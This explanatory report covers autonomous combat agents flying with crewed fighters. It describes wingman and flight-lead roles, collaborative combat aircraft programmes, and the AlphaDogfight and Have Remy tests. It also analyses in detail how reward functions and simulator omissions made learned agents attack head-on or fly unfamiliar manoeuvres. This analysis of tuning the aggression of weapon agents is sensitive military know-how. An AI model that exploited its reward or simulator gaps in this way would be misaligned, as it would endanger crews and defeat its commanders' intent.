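# Trust and role assignment in human-machine teams with autonomous combat agents

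## Wingmen, flight leads and learned combat agents

Human-machine teaming in air combat means flying crewed fighters together with uncrewed aircraft that do part of the fighting themselves. These aircraft rely on autonomous combat agents, software that chooses a combat vehicle's manoeuvres or actions without a person steering it. Some agents follow instructions written by programmers, while others learn by trial and error in simulation. A learned agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, and others have since flown the X-62A, a modified F-16. The US Air Force is now buying uncrewed jets, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), to fly and fight with its crewed fighters.

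Officials and journalists usually call these drones "wingmen". In a fighter squadron, a wingman has set duties and quite narrow limits, and the job is the most junior in a series of roles that pilots take years to work through.

### Who does what in a formation

Fighters rarely go into combat alone. The basic unit is a pair, called a two-ship, and two pairs make a four-ship. In *The flight lead concept*, a column for airmen at a training base in Oklahoma, Callaghan (2013) gave added firepower and mutual support as the two biggest reasons for flying this way.

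The flight lead directs the formation and decides its tactics. The U.S. Air Force's *F-16--Aircrew Training* (2025) describes the flight lead as "the pilot responsible for overall mission conduct", from the first preparation to the debriefing after landing, regardless of position in the formation. The lead briefs the plan, assigns targets, decides in the air whether to continue or leave, and is responsible for getting everyone home. Callaghan told the airmen that a lead who misjudges a risk can take the wingmen into a situation that neither lead nor wingmen can escape, however good they are.

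The wingman supports the flight lead and follows the lead's plan. In *How to be a Great Wingman*, Vicars (2015), by then a squadron commander, looked back on the job and listed four tasks in order of priority: keep the flight lead in sight, hold the assigned position, shoot down what the lead says to shoot down, and put bombs on the target. The first two tasks involve no weapons. As a wingman, Vicars had the authority to decide only how to carry out these tasks.

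Much of a wingman's duty to the lead is to avoid a collision. Under the U.S. Air Force's *F-16—Operations Procedures* (2026), wingmen manoeuvre relative to the lead and are normally responsible for keeping the two flight paths apart. The lead takes over when the wingman cannot do this, for instance while fighting an enemy aircraft or after losing sight of the lead. A wingman who loses sight at 16,900 feet calls "Blind 16.9". If the lead cannot see the wingman either, the lead directs the two aircraft to altitudes at least 500 feet apart, or 1,000 feet apart when they are higher up. If nobody answers the call, the pilot who made it turns away from the other's last known position. These procedures depend on each pilot knowing at every moment which of them is watching the other.

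Wingmen must tell the lead at once if they cannot fulfil a task, and leads should avoid giving wingmen tasks beyond their abilities. Wingmen must also be ready to take over as lead when told to.

By default, a wingman only carries out the flight lead's decisions, as Vicars's account suggests. But the U.S. Air Force also lets a flight lead pass the "tactical lead" to a wingman for a specific task. The wingman may then make tactical decisions for the whole flight, while the flight lead keeps overall authority and responsibility. Instructors may similarly let any pilot lead part of a mission while remaining responsible for the flight. So in fighter squadrons, one person can already make decisions for which another is responsible, at least for short periods and between people who have trained together.

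The mission commander oversees the flight leads and directs several aircraft or formations towards one objective. The commander plans, coordinates, briefs and runs the mission, and may delegate part of it to a deputy. A mission may combine different types of aircraft and different services. Flight leads still run their own formations within the plan.

### Why pilots earn these roles in stages

The U.S. Air Force sets out the following steps for its F-16 pilots.

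| Role | What it takes | What the pilot may then do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wingman | A basic course on the aircraft, then mission training with the squadron, normally within 90 days | Fly in support of a flight lead |
| Flight lead | 250 F-16 sorties before the upgrade begins, an instructor's supervision throughout it, and a final flight with the squadron commander or a delegate | Lead a pair at first, later four aircraft, and more than four with the commander's approval |
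| Mission commander | Certification to lead four aircraft, one large mission observed from planning to debriefing, then at least one run under an instructor | Lead large forces made up of several formations |

The figure of 250 applies to pilots whose first fighter is the F-16. It falls to 100 for pilots who have been wingmen in another fighter and to 50 for those who have been flight leads in one. These reductions are a rough estimate of how much experience carries over between fighters.

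A pilot needs more than flying hours to earn the role. Before certifying a pilot, the squadron commander interviews them in person about its duties and authority, and may attach restrictions. Permission is also specific to the task. In low-altitude training, pilots first earn clearance to fly down to 500 feet, then 300, then 100, and the commander bases the limit on the lowest height at which the pilot has shown proficiency in every required task. Clearances can also lapse, and a new pilot who misses certain required training past a grace period drops back to a lower status.

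Pilots presumably advance in stages because each step up raises the number of people one pilot's mistake can kill, and because supervisors can watch a pilot at length in a smaller job before handing over a bigger one. Supervisors assume that someone who has shown good judgement over several hundred flights will probably show it on the next one, even if that flight is somewhat different. This assumption rarely needs stating for people, but it is much less clear that it holds for software.

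### Close and distant combat

Air combat comes in two broad forms. One is the dogfight, which is fought within visual range and depends on geometry and energy. The U.S. Air Force trains its pilots one against one for this kind of fight, on problems of range, closing speed, angle and turning room. Each pilot tries to reach a position from which to fire, or to spoil the opponent's shot.

Beyond visual range, crews find each other with radar and other sensors and fight with missiles over tens of miles. A missile may take a minute or so to arrive, so the pilot who fired it has to decide how long to keep supporting it with radar and when to turn away from any missiles the enemy has fired back. The pilot may not know how many opponents there are or whether a radar contact is hostile. Coordination matters more at this range because one aircraft can search while another shoots.

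Close air combat suits software better than long-range combat because programmers can simulate it more accurately. A close fight between two aircraft is a compact problem with well-understood physics and, usually, an obvious winner. A long-range fight depends on sensors, jamming and the performance of enemy missiles, and the available intelligence on these limits how accurate a simulation can be. This may help to explain why Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started with dogfights and planned to move to longer ranges only once pilots could trust the software up close.

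The same programme proposed a division of labour that recurs throughout the field. A person develops the overall strategy, selects the targets and chooses the weapons, while the software handles the details of manoeuvre and engagement tactics. DARPA described this as turning the pilot from the operator of one aircraft into a mission commander. On the ladder above, the software has rather more than a wingman's job, because in a human formation the flight lead decides the engagement tactics.

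### Learned and rule-based agents

A rule-based agent follows instructions its programmers wrote, such as to turn hard towards an opponent that is behind and closing. Engineers can read the rules, and when the aircraft does something odd they can usually find the line responsible. However, somebody has to foresee each situation. Large sets of rules can also interact in ways their writers did not expect, so rule-based agents are not necessarily fully predictable.

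A learned agent gets its behaviour from training, usually by reinforcement learning. The process is a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, for example its own speed and height and the opponent's relative position. It responds with an action, such as a movement of stick and throttle. The simulator works out what happens next and returns a number, the reward. The trained mapping from observations to actions is the policy, in practice a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers, and the rule that assigns the rewards is the reward function. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of

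r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

If an agent acts ten times a second and its discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away for about 0.2%. An agent trained with those settings will strongly favor gaining position over the next few seconds. The fuel it needs to get home will hardly affect its choices unless the designers account for fuel in the reward in some other way.

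The reward function matters even more. It could give the agent a point for every second the opponent is in its gunsight, subtract a point for every second it is in the opponent's, and subtract a hundred for hitting the ground. That function would not reward Vicars's first two duties, staying in sight of the lead and holding position, so training would give the agent no reason to do either. The agent might become excellent at one-on-one combat but be hopeless as a wingman.

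Agents can also train through self-play, in which an agent fights copies or earlier versions of itself. Its opponents improve as it does, and nobody has to supply thousands of recorded human dogfights. Self-play can produce tactics that no pilot taught, but it can also leave the agent unprepared for opponents unlike those it met in training. Engineers normally freeze the agent's learned policy before the aircraft flies, so the agent no longer learns.

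After training, the engineers have a file of numbers, and no one can point to a line in it that caused a given turn. They can test the policy in as many simulated situations as their resources allow and retrain it if they dislike the results, but retraining to fix one behaviour may change others.

A real combat drone mixes learned and conventional software. A learned policy might choose the next manoeuvre while conventional flight-control code moves the control surfaces and keeps the aircraft within its structural limits. Designers can add run-time assurance to both, a separate, simpler system that overrides the agent when it is about to break a safety limit. Crewed F-16s already carry a similar system, which automatically pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Its margins must be set carefully because it can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Under U.S. Air Force procedures,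 pilots working below 500 feet may select a less cautious setting to avoid the "nuisance fly-ups" that the normal one can produce.

Weapon use is subject to further human control. In 2026 a prototype CCA fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the aircraft can run the firing sequence by itself within limits that a pilot sets, but a human operator decides whether to release any weapon. The Air Force calls the aircraft "semi-autonomous", which could describe either learned or rule-based software.

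### Where things stand in late 2026

The Air Force has ordered the General Atomics FQ-42 Vengeance and the Anduril FQ-44 Fury into production for the first phase of the programme. (A Y prefix, as in YFQ-44A, marks a prototype.) D'Urso (2026) reported in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* that the June 2026 awards covered the mission autonomy software as well as the aircraft. According to Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, the aircraft should begin entering service around the end of the decade, and the Air Force wants at least 500 by 2032. Trevithick (2026) noted in September, in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, that this target is higher than the plans the Air Force had stated shortly before. Both dates are goals, and going from first service to 500 aircraft in two or three years would be fast.

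F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control CCAs from the air, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47. The first such flight with one of the designs now on order took place in early October 2026. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, whose autonomy software carried them out in a series of manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside both CCA designs during the summer without controlling them.

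A year earlier, on 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot had used a tablet to command a different drone, an existing General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger, over a Nevada test range (Defense One, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*, 2025). The drone directed in October 2026, unlike the Avenger, is one the Air Force is buying.

Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported in November that CCAs running Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software, had for the first time flown in a multi-aircraft formation and carried out beyond-visual-range tactics against other aircraft. How many drones one pilot will direct remains unsettled. Past proposals range from three to eight, and one Air Force general warned in December that pilots could be overwhelmed by the data.

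Other countries are working on similar aircraft. Boeing's Australian arm developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat with the Royal Australian Air Force, and the aircraft first flew in 2021. Britain calls its equivalents autonomous collaborative platforms. Hill (2026), in *Silent vanguard*, compared tenders for such platforms and discussed the need for Britain to invest in the autonomy they depend on.

An FQ-44 will reach its first squadron without the kind of record a commander uses to certify a pilot. Its software may have fought more simulated battles than any pilot could in a lifetime, but no instructor will have watched it hold formation for 250 sorties and then approved it to lead. How do learned agents fight differently from pilots, and why? Which roles in a formation can people trust them with? Who is responsible for what a team of people and machines does?

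## How learned agents differ from pilots in tactics and risk-taking

In the best-known contest between a learned agent and a fighter pilot, the agent won by flying straight at the pilot and shooting first, a tactic that American pilots are not allowed to practise in training. Agents in later tests have used more familiar tactics. Those that dodged simulated missiles in a real aircraft in 2025 mostly flew the manoeuvres pilots expected, with some odd exceptions. Fighter pilots who reviewed long-range agents in a simulator recognised tactics from their own training. Learned agents therefore probably do not share a single style of fighting. How an agent fights seems to depend mostly on what its reward function scores and what its simulator leaves out.

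### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 as a cheap first step towards its ACE programme. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the contest. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives an insider account. Eight teams each built an agent to fly a simulated F-16, armed only with guns, against one other F-16. The teams included Lockheed Martin, a university research institute and Heron Systems, a small company that was not one of the usual defence contractors.

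In the early rounds, the agents fought opponents written by the laboratory, ranging from a simple one that flew straight and level to the best, which had trained through self-play. The finals took place online on 18–20 August 2020. On the last day, the four leading teams met in a knockout with 20 engagements per match. Heron beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2 in its semi-final and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final.

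Heron's agent then fought a pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, who flew from a simulated cockpit with a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, which began from neutral positions. Most ended quickly at the merge, when two fighters meet and pass each other. Banger flew much as F-16 pilots learn to fly, and could not cope with the accuracy of the agent's shots from the front. Banger survived the early merges only in the fifth, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight.

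In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander counted 15 valid gun shots by the agent and none by the pilot. The commander explained that a pilot closing head-on has around three seconds to judge range, lead and plane of motion, fire, and avoid a collision. The agent repeatedly refined its aim within that time. It also seemed to manage its speed and height efficiently, which takes up part of even a proficient pilot's attention. It could turn at 9 g for as long as the aircraft allowed. A person at 9 g has to strain every muscle in the legs and abdomen to stay conscious, although the agent's human opponent did not have to do this in the simulator.

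The contest was unrealistic in ways that favoured the software. Its agents received error-free data on the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. Aviation Today (2020) reported that an Air Force weapons-school graduate who co-hosted the event called Heron's aiming "superhuman" but cautioned that nobody gets such perfect information in a real fight. The laboratory designed Banger's display to match what the agent received, but Banger had to read it while looking for the opponent. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that Bell, of Heron, also acknowledged that the set-up put the pilot at a disadvantage. The trials also left out missiles, radar, wingmen and rules of engagement.

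Heron's agent had far more practice than Banger, though how much more is unclear. *AI Versus Ace*, a DeepLearning.AI news item from the week after the finals, reported that the agent trained on 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to roughly 12 years of combat experience. These figures cannot both be right, because 12 years would leave about a tenth of a second per dogfight. Four billion simulator steps at ten steps a second would take nearly 13 years, so the 4 billion may be a count of steps rather than dogfights.

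### Missile evasion in a real aircraft

Have Remy, a 2025 Air Force project, tested a different skill in flight: steering a fighter away from an incoming missile. Students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on the agents. Aerospace America reported in 2026 that Lockheed built dozens of them and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, in the hope that real flight would fall within the range of those variations. The best agents moved on to more accurate simulators, and at least five flew the X-62A in about half a dozen live flights over California.

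The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The agent then tried to dodge a simulated missile. The crew took control back once the agent had succeeded, failed or exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed counted more than 100 test points across the flights, according to The Aviationist.

Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said that the agents mostly behaved as expected, such as by weaving or by rolling 180 degrees and pulling. At times, though, they did things that a fighter pilot would not recognise as a traditional way of evading a missile. James Wang, a flight test engineer in the front seat, described one left turn. A pilot would normally bank left and pull back on the stick, which presses the crew into their seats. The agent instead banked right and pushed the stick forward. The aircraft swung left through a wide outside turn and then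 dived, while the crew floated up from their seats in negative g. Wang remembered the flight as "extremely nauseating".

Pilots avoid sustained negative g because it forces blood towards the head, and the body tolerates much less of it than of positive g. An agent has no reason to avoid it unless its designers build one into the reward. The agent's outside turn was not necessarily a better manoeuvre, though. An F-16 can turn much harder under positive g than under negative g, so the turn was probably gentler than the usual kind, and neither published account reports that it defeated the missile. The behaviour may have persisted through training because nothing in the reward discouraged it.

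The project's participants mainly wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to a real aircraft, and they agreed that it did. The project did not aim to compare agents with pilots, and some of its scenarios offered no escape. The evidence on tactics comes from what a few crew members remembered of a handful of flights. It suggests that unfamiliar manoeuvres occur outside simulators but are the exception.

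### Long-range combat

Beyond-visual-range combat is harder for reinforcement learning. *BVR Sim* (2026), which presents an open simulator for training agents, attributes this to partial information, the need for several aircraft to make decisions together, and the delayed and often irreversible effects of those decisions. For instance, an agent cannot recall a missile it fired too early.

The best published evidence that learned agents can fight in a familiar way comes from Brazil. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, trained a policy to fly two simulated F-16s against two others. The aircraft started head-on, 20 to 60 nautical miles apart, and the policy chose a new heading and speed about every five seconds. Its main reward compared, for each pairing of a friendly and an enemy aircraft, how far each was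 pointing away from the other:

(enemy's angle away from us − our angle away from the enemy) / 180

The result is +1 for a friendly aircraft directly behind a fleeing enemy, −1 for the reverse, and 0 when the two meet head-on. Training used the average over all four pairings, plus a term for having enough speed to exploit a good angle.

Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots watched recordings of the trained agents. They recognised mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and adaptive targeting from their own training, although nobody had programmed the two aircraft to cooperate. In earlier informal tests, Dantas and colleagues had rewarded each aircraft for its own angle or closeness to an opponent. Those agents pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. The teamwork therefore seems to have come from the choice of reward, although the researchers did not run a controlled comparison.

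This is a useful but fairly weak counter-example to the idea that learned agents always fight strangely. The fights were at a constant altitude, against opponents that did not adapt. The policy also replaced only one part of a larger rule-based program, which still handled collision avoidance, reactions to threats and formation flight. An episode ended as soon as one of those higher-priority functions had to step in, so the policy practised approaching and gaining position, while human-written rules handled the most dangerous moments. The pilots also judged recordings by eye, which is a poor way to measure how often unfamiliar patterns occur, though it works well for noticing familiar ones.

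Live long-range tests have also begun. In late 2022, agents from an Air Force Research Laboratory programme flew the X-62A against a simulated opponent. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab put an agent called Centaur in control of a Gripen E, a current production fighter. Helsing (2025), the German company that made Centaur, says it trained the agent with self-play reinforcement learning. On its third flight, on 3 June 2025, Centaur flew against a crewed Gripen D. It manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire simulated missiles (The War Zone, *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, 2025). In some runs, the testers cut off data from supporting command-and-control aircraft to see how well the agent performed without it.

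Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a test pilot, concluded that a human win against such an opponent "is not a given". But Saab sells the aircraft, and the article gives no tally of wins and losses. In November 2026 Saab announced a family of agents developed in-house. According to *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026), they use several AI techniques to make tactical decisions. *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that one has already flown a Gripen E by itself in long-range scenarios. These flights show that software can fly a frontline fighter through a long-range engagement, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it takes more risks than a pilot would.

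### How a reward function teaches a head-on attack

The clearest public explanation of the AlphaDogfight tactics comes from the runner-up, Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN. Its design can show how such tactics arise, but not exactly how Heron's agent developed them. Like Heron's agent, PHANG-MAN beat an instructor-course graduate 5-0, partly with aggressive shots from head-on and from the side. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) gives PHANG-MAN's reward functions in full.

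The tactics make sense once one knows how the simulator scored a hit. It fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage for as long as it kept its nose within about one degree of the opponent at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. With the distance d in feet, the rate was

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

This gives 0 at 3,000 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 1 at 500 feet. A fight ended after 300 seconds or when an aircraft's health reached zero. An aircraft's health also went to zero if it dropped below 1,000 feet.

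If two F-16s fly straight at each other at about 370 knots each, the gap closes at 1,250 feet per second, and they cross the 2,500 feet of scoring range in two seconds. Over that time the damage rate climbs steadily from 0 to 1, averaging 0.5, so an aircraft with perfect aim does 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 damage. Assuming each aircraft starts with a health of 1, a single pass is exactly enough to kill. At higher closing speeds, one pass would not be enough.

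A pilot who is not trying to shoot during that pass gives the agent two seconds to fire unopposed. If both sides shot perfectly, they would destroy each other at the same instant, so a tiny difference in aim decides the fight. Lockheed's team found that identical networks run on different graphics chips produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million, which sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed the problem by rounding the numbers.

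PHANG-MAN consisted of three policies that its designers trained separately, plus a fourth, the selector, that chose between them ten times a second. The "control zone" policy learned to get behind an opponent and stay there, as pilots do. The two "shooter" policies had a different reward. In place of the control zone policy's score for relative position, they had a simple penalty for not pointing at the opponent. Putting three positions into the published formulas shows how much this changed:

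| Position | Control zone policy's position score | Shooters' pointing score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behind the opponent and pointing at it | +1 | 0 (the best possible) |
| Head-on, each pointing at the other | −1 | 0 (the best possible) |
| Opponent behind and pointing at the agent | −1 | −1 |

The control zone policy's reward scored meeting an opponent head-on as badly as having one on its tail, while the shooters' reward scored it as highly as sitting behind the opponent. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The designers produced this aggression just by leaving out of the score whether the opponent was pointing back, which is what makes a head-on approach unattractive.

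Those rewards also included terms for giving and taking fire. The selector's reward was 5 for hitting the opponent and −5 for being in its sights, so an equal trade of fire netted zero and a slightly better one was worth having. The agent also had a short horizon. The three lower policies acted 50 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward two seconds away, about the length of one head-on pass, counted for 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1%.

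But PHANG-MAN was less aggressive than Heron's agent, and it lost the final partly for that reason. Inside about 800 feet, it tended to turn away and prepare for the next exchange while Heron's agent kept shooting. In the example above, an aircraft that breaks off at 800 feet gives up only the last quarter of a second of firing, but it does 0.77 damage while its opponent does 1.0. This fits what Pope and colleagues saw in most of the fights, where PHANG-MAN did not survive the first exchange and Heron's agent finished with a little health left. PHANG-MAN scored 7% more shots overall, but from further away, where they did less damage.

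Its designers suspect that they accidentally taught it to break off. At normal health, exchanges of fire ended too quickly for the shooter policies to get much practice, so the team multiplied both aircraft's health by ten during that training. Because the aircraft could then survive more damage, there was more to gain from preparing for the next pass.

Another possible cause is that, in the published formulas, the reward for hitting the opponent faded at close range. At 800 feet it was only about 2% of its full value, while the penalty for being in the opponent's sights was still at full strength. Under the contest's rules, a hit at that distance did nearly the maximum damage, but the agent may have turned away because it had almost no reward to gain by staying. Either way, a technical choice made to help training changed how boldly the agent fought.

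### What pilots learn to do instead

American pilots train under rules that prohibit most of what the agents did. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) requires a pilot making a gun attack from within 45 degrees of the target's nose to stop shooting before coming within 9,000 feet. That is three times the maximum gun range in the AlphaDogfight simulator, so the rule would have forbidden every head-on shot in the contest. Two aircraft that meet head-on must each clear to the right unless that would make their paths cross. They must normally stay at least 500 feet apart, or 1,000 feet at night and in some student training. Pilots must also assume that their adversary cannot see them and may act unpredictably.

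In training, real pilots may manoeuvre without restriction only above 5,000 feet, whereas the simulated floor was 1,000 feet. A real pilot would have had to stop long before the low turning contest that ended Banger's fifth fight.

Pilots are not expected to follow these peacetime training rules in war, such as clearing to the right, but the rules still shape how they fight. The Navy squadron commander pointed out that most aviators have no habit of shooting from the front because they cannot practise it, and that a person would be unlikely to hit with such a shot anyway.

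The rules exist because aircraft that point at each other can collide. Pope and colleagues list gun damage, the altitude floor and the clock as the ways a fight could end in the AlphaDogfight simulator, but not collision. Guns did no damage inside 500 feet, so an agent gained nothing by flying closer, but apparently it wasn't penalized for doing so. PHANG-MAN's control zone policy did have a penalty for getting too close, but only when chasing an opponent from behind, to stop the agent overshooting.

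The difference would be large in the air. At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, an aircraft that keeps aiming at its opponent until they are 500 feet apart has 0.4 seconds left before impact. Even if it could reach 9 g instantly, which no aircraft can, it would move only about 23 feet aside in that time, less than the wingspan of an F-16.

### What makes an agent look reckless

People who watch an agent fly at an opponent tend to say it takes more risks than a pilot would. This can mean several things, and each calls for a different remedy.

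One possibility is that the agent places a low value on its own loss. Suppose that shooting down the enemy is worth 1, losing one's own aircraft costs L, and declining the fight is worth 0. If p is the chance of winning, attacking is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

| Cost of a loss compared with the value of a win (L) | Attack pays when the chance of winning is above |
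| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

PHANG-MAN's equal weights correspond roughly to L = 1, although they applied to seconds of fire rather than whole fights. A pilot who considers dying a hundred times worse than missing a kill would need to be almost certain of winning. Neither weighting is irrational. A commander willing to trade four cheap drones for one enemy fighter has L = 0.25, and a drone that attacked at odds of one in four would be doing what that commander wanted. Problems arise when a designer chooses L because it makes training work well and nobody checks whether it matches what the air force would accept.

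Declining to attack is often worth something too, since the aircraft may get a better chance later. If declining is worth v, the threshold rises to (L + v) / (1 + L). With L = 1 and v = 0.4, the agent should attack only if its chance of success is above 70%. Training with tenfold health probably had a similar effect on PHANG-MAN, by making the next pass look more valuable than it was.

Alternatively, the agent may shoot better. A pilot and an agent that both have L = 1 should both attack when their chance of winning is above 50%. If the pilot would win a head-on exchange 30% of the time and the agent 90%, the pilot should turn away and the agent should attack. The agent is not being more reckless, because both value losses identically. Better shooting was probably a large part of Heron's advantage. If real sensors spoiled its aim, the agent would need to become more cautious, but one trained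 only with perfect data might not.

The agent may also have trained in a simulator that omits some of the hazards of real flight. Suppose it wins 90% of head-on passes in simulation and L is 3, so it should attack when its chance of winning is above 75%. If one in five real passes ends in a collision, which counts as a loss, the true chance of winning is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and the agent should not attack. It still does, because it learned in simulation that the chance is 90%. Choosing L more carefully would not reveal this error, because L was already correct.

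Finally, an agent could prefer gambles, choosing a risky option over a safe one that is better on average. Standard reinforcement learning does not normally produce this preference, because it maximises expected reward and so makes an agent indifferent between a certain 0.5 and a coin toss between 0 and 1. PHANG-MAN's training method added a bonus for randomness in the agent's choice of actions, so that it explored more during training. This can look like a love of risk, but the bonus did not reward uncertain outcomes as such. Low valuation of losses, good aim and missing hazards seem enough to explain the evidence from AlphaDogfight and Have Remy without a preference for gambles.

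These cases look the same to teammates, so they struggle to predict what the agent will do when conditions change. An engineer can distinguish the cases by varying one condition at a time. If the engineer adds noise to the agent's aim, an agent with accurate estimates should attack less often. If the missing hazard was the cause, adding collisions to the simulator and retraining should change the agent's behaviour. If the agent still attacks after both changes, at odds its commander would refuse, the problem is the reward.

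### Is the aggression only an artefact of scoring?

A sceptic could argue that the agents flew at each other only because of the video game's rules, which gave the most points for shooting at 500 feet and apparently none for avoiding a collision. On this view, the aggression would disappear under different rules. PHANG-MAN supports much of this argument, since its shooting agents learned to attack head-on after their designers dropped the score for position. The Brazilian agents, whose reward did depend on position, reportedly flew in ways that pilots found familiar.

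The scoring cannot explain everything, however. Heron's agent beat other agents that had prepared for the same contest under the same rules, so it must have had advantages in aim or timing. It also won the fifth fight against Banger, after the quick head-on kill had failed. Have Remy had no guns, damage formula or opponent to fly at, yet its agents occasionally flew manoeuvres that pilots did not recognise. These manoeuvres were not especially aggressive, which suggests that head-on gunnery is one instance of a more general tendency towards unfamiliar tactics.

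Calling a learned agent's behaviour an "artefact" is also problematic, because every such agent is a product of some scoring rule, including whichever one ends up in a combat aircraft. Pilots are products of their training too. Part of Banger's disadvantage was a habit formed under peacetime safety rules, and an enemy drone would not have that habit. If head-on shots actually work and the drone is cheap, a pilot's reluctance to take them may be the artefact.

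The AlphaDogfight results are poor evidence that an agent in a real aircraft would attack head-on, especially in a war where missiles would usually decide the fight before guns came into range. They are much better evidence that an agent will use whatever tactics its simulator allows and its reward favours, even if they look strange to a pilot. This should concern anyone writing the reward for a mission more complicated than a duel.

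### Making an agent more or less cautious

The most direct way to change how much risk an agent takes is to change its reward and retrain it. PHANG-MAN's two shooters show that a small change can be enough. The "conservative" shooter earned the same reward for a hit across most of gun range, while the "aggressive" one earned twice as much at 1,000 feet as at 2,900. The aggressive shooter learned to take the more damaging close shots, which exposed it to counter-attack. The conservative one focused on holding a position from which it could keep scoring.

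Neither shooter was better against every opponent. The conservative shooter won about 28% of its fights against the most aggressive versions of the full agent and 22% against the most defensive versions. The aggressive shooter won about 19% and 22%, respectively. How aggressive an agent should be evidently depends on its opponent, which is why the full agent switched between policies.

Rewards of this kind are hard to get right because each added term can have unintended effects. DeMay and colleagues note that extra rewards based on expert knowledge are prone to this and also limit the solutions an agent can find. For example, a heavy penalty for coming within 500 feet of another aircraft might make the agent safer, but it might also teach the agent to avoid close combat altogether, or to fly at opponents that it expects to turn away first.

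Another approach, risk-sensitive training, keeps the same rewards but changes what the agent is trained to maximise. Ordinary training maximises the average result. A risk-sensitive method may subtract a penalty for how widely the results vary, or it may maximise the average of only the worst results, such as the worst 10%, a measure known as conditional value at risk.

Its effect on the attack decision is easy to work out. With L = 1, every win counts +1 and every loss −1. If more than 10% of attacks end in a loss, the worst 10% are all losses and their average is −1, so the agent should decline. The average rises above zero only when losses make up less than half of that worst tenth, which means less than 5% of all attacks. The agent therefore needs a 95% chance of winning, where ordinary training would have it attack at anything above 50%. More generally, if training looks at the worst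 fraction a of results, the threshold is

p > 1 − a / (1 + L)

and with a = 1 this turns back into the ordinary rule. For a simple choice between fighting and leaving, then, looking at the worst 10% with L = 1 has the same effect as raising L to 19. The methods come apart in more complicated fights. A higher L discourages tactics that lose aircraft. Risk-sensitive training also discourages tactics whose results vary for other reasons, for instance because nobody knows how far the enemy's missiles can reach. It is slower, though, since a method that learns from the worst tenth of fights makes little use of the other nine tenths.

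Extra caution can leave a force worse off, particularly a large force of drones. If drones make 100 separate attacks, each with an 80% chance of winning and L = 1, they average 80 wins and 20 losses, a net gain of 60. If the outcomes are independent, the actual total will usually be close to that. An agent that insists on a 95% chance would decline all 100 attacks and forgo that gain. An air force with cheap uncrewed aircraft can average its results over a hundred fights in a way that a pilot, who has one life, cannot.

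However, the outcomes may well not be independent. A hundred drones running the same policy share blind spots, and an enemy who finds a manoeuvre that defeats one can use it against the rest. The 80% would then be closer to one large bet than to a hundred separate ones. Pilots vary in skill and habit, which gives a human squadron some protection against this.

Changing the reward or using risk-sensitive training does not help with a hazard that the simulator leaves out. For example, if two simulated aircraft can pass through each other, the worst tenth of head-on passes will include many lost gunfights but no collisions.

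## What trust in a machine is and how it is measured

A pilot flying beside an uncrewed jet cannot tell from the cockpit whether it attacks boldly because its aim is accurate or because the simulator it trained in left out a hazard. The pilot still has to decide whether to let the jet fight on its own. Researchers usually discuss that decision in terms of trust. In everyday speech, trust can mean a feeling, a choice or a judgement about the machine, so an experiment can easily measure one of these while its readers have another in mind.

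### Four terms

Trust is a person's willingness to risk harm from another's actions because they expect those actions to turn out well. Most research on automation uses a definition from a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) also defines trust in terms of vulnerability. People need to trust a machine only when its failure would have consequences, so they may trust it differently in a simulator than in flight.

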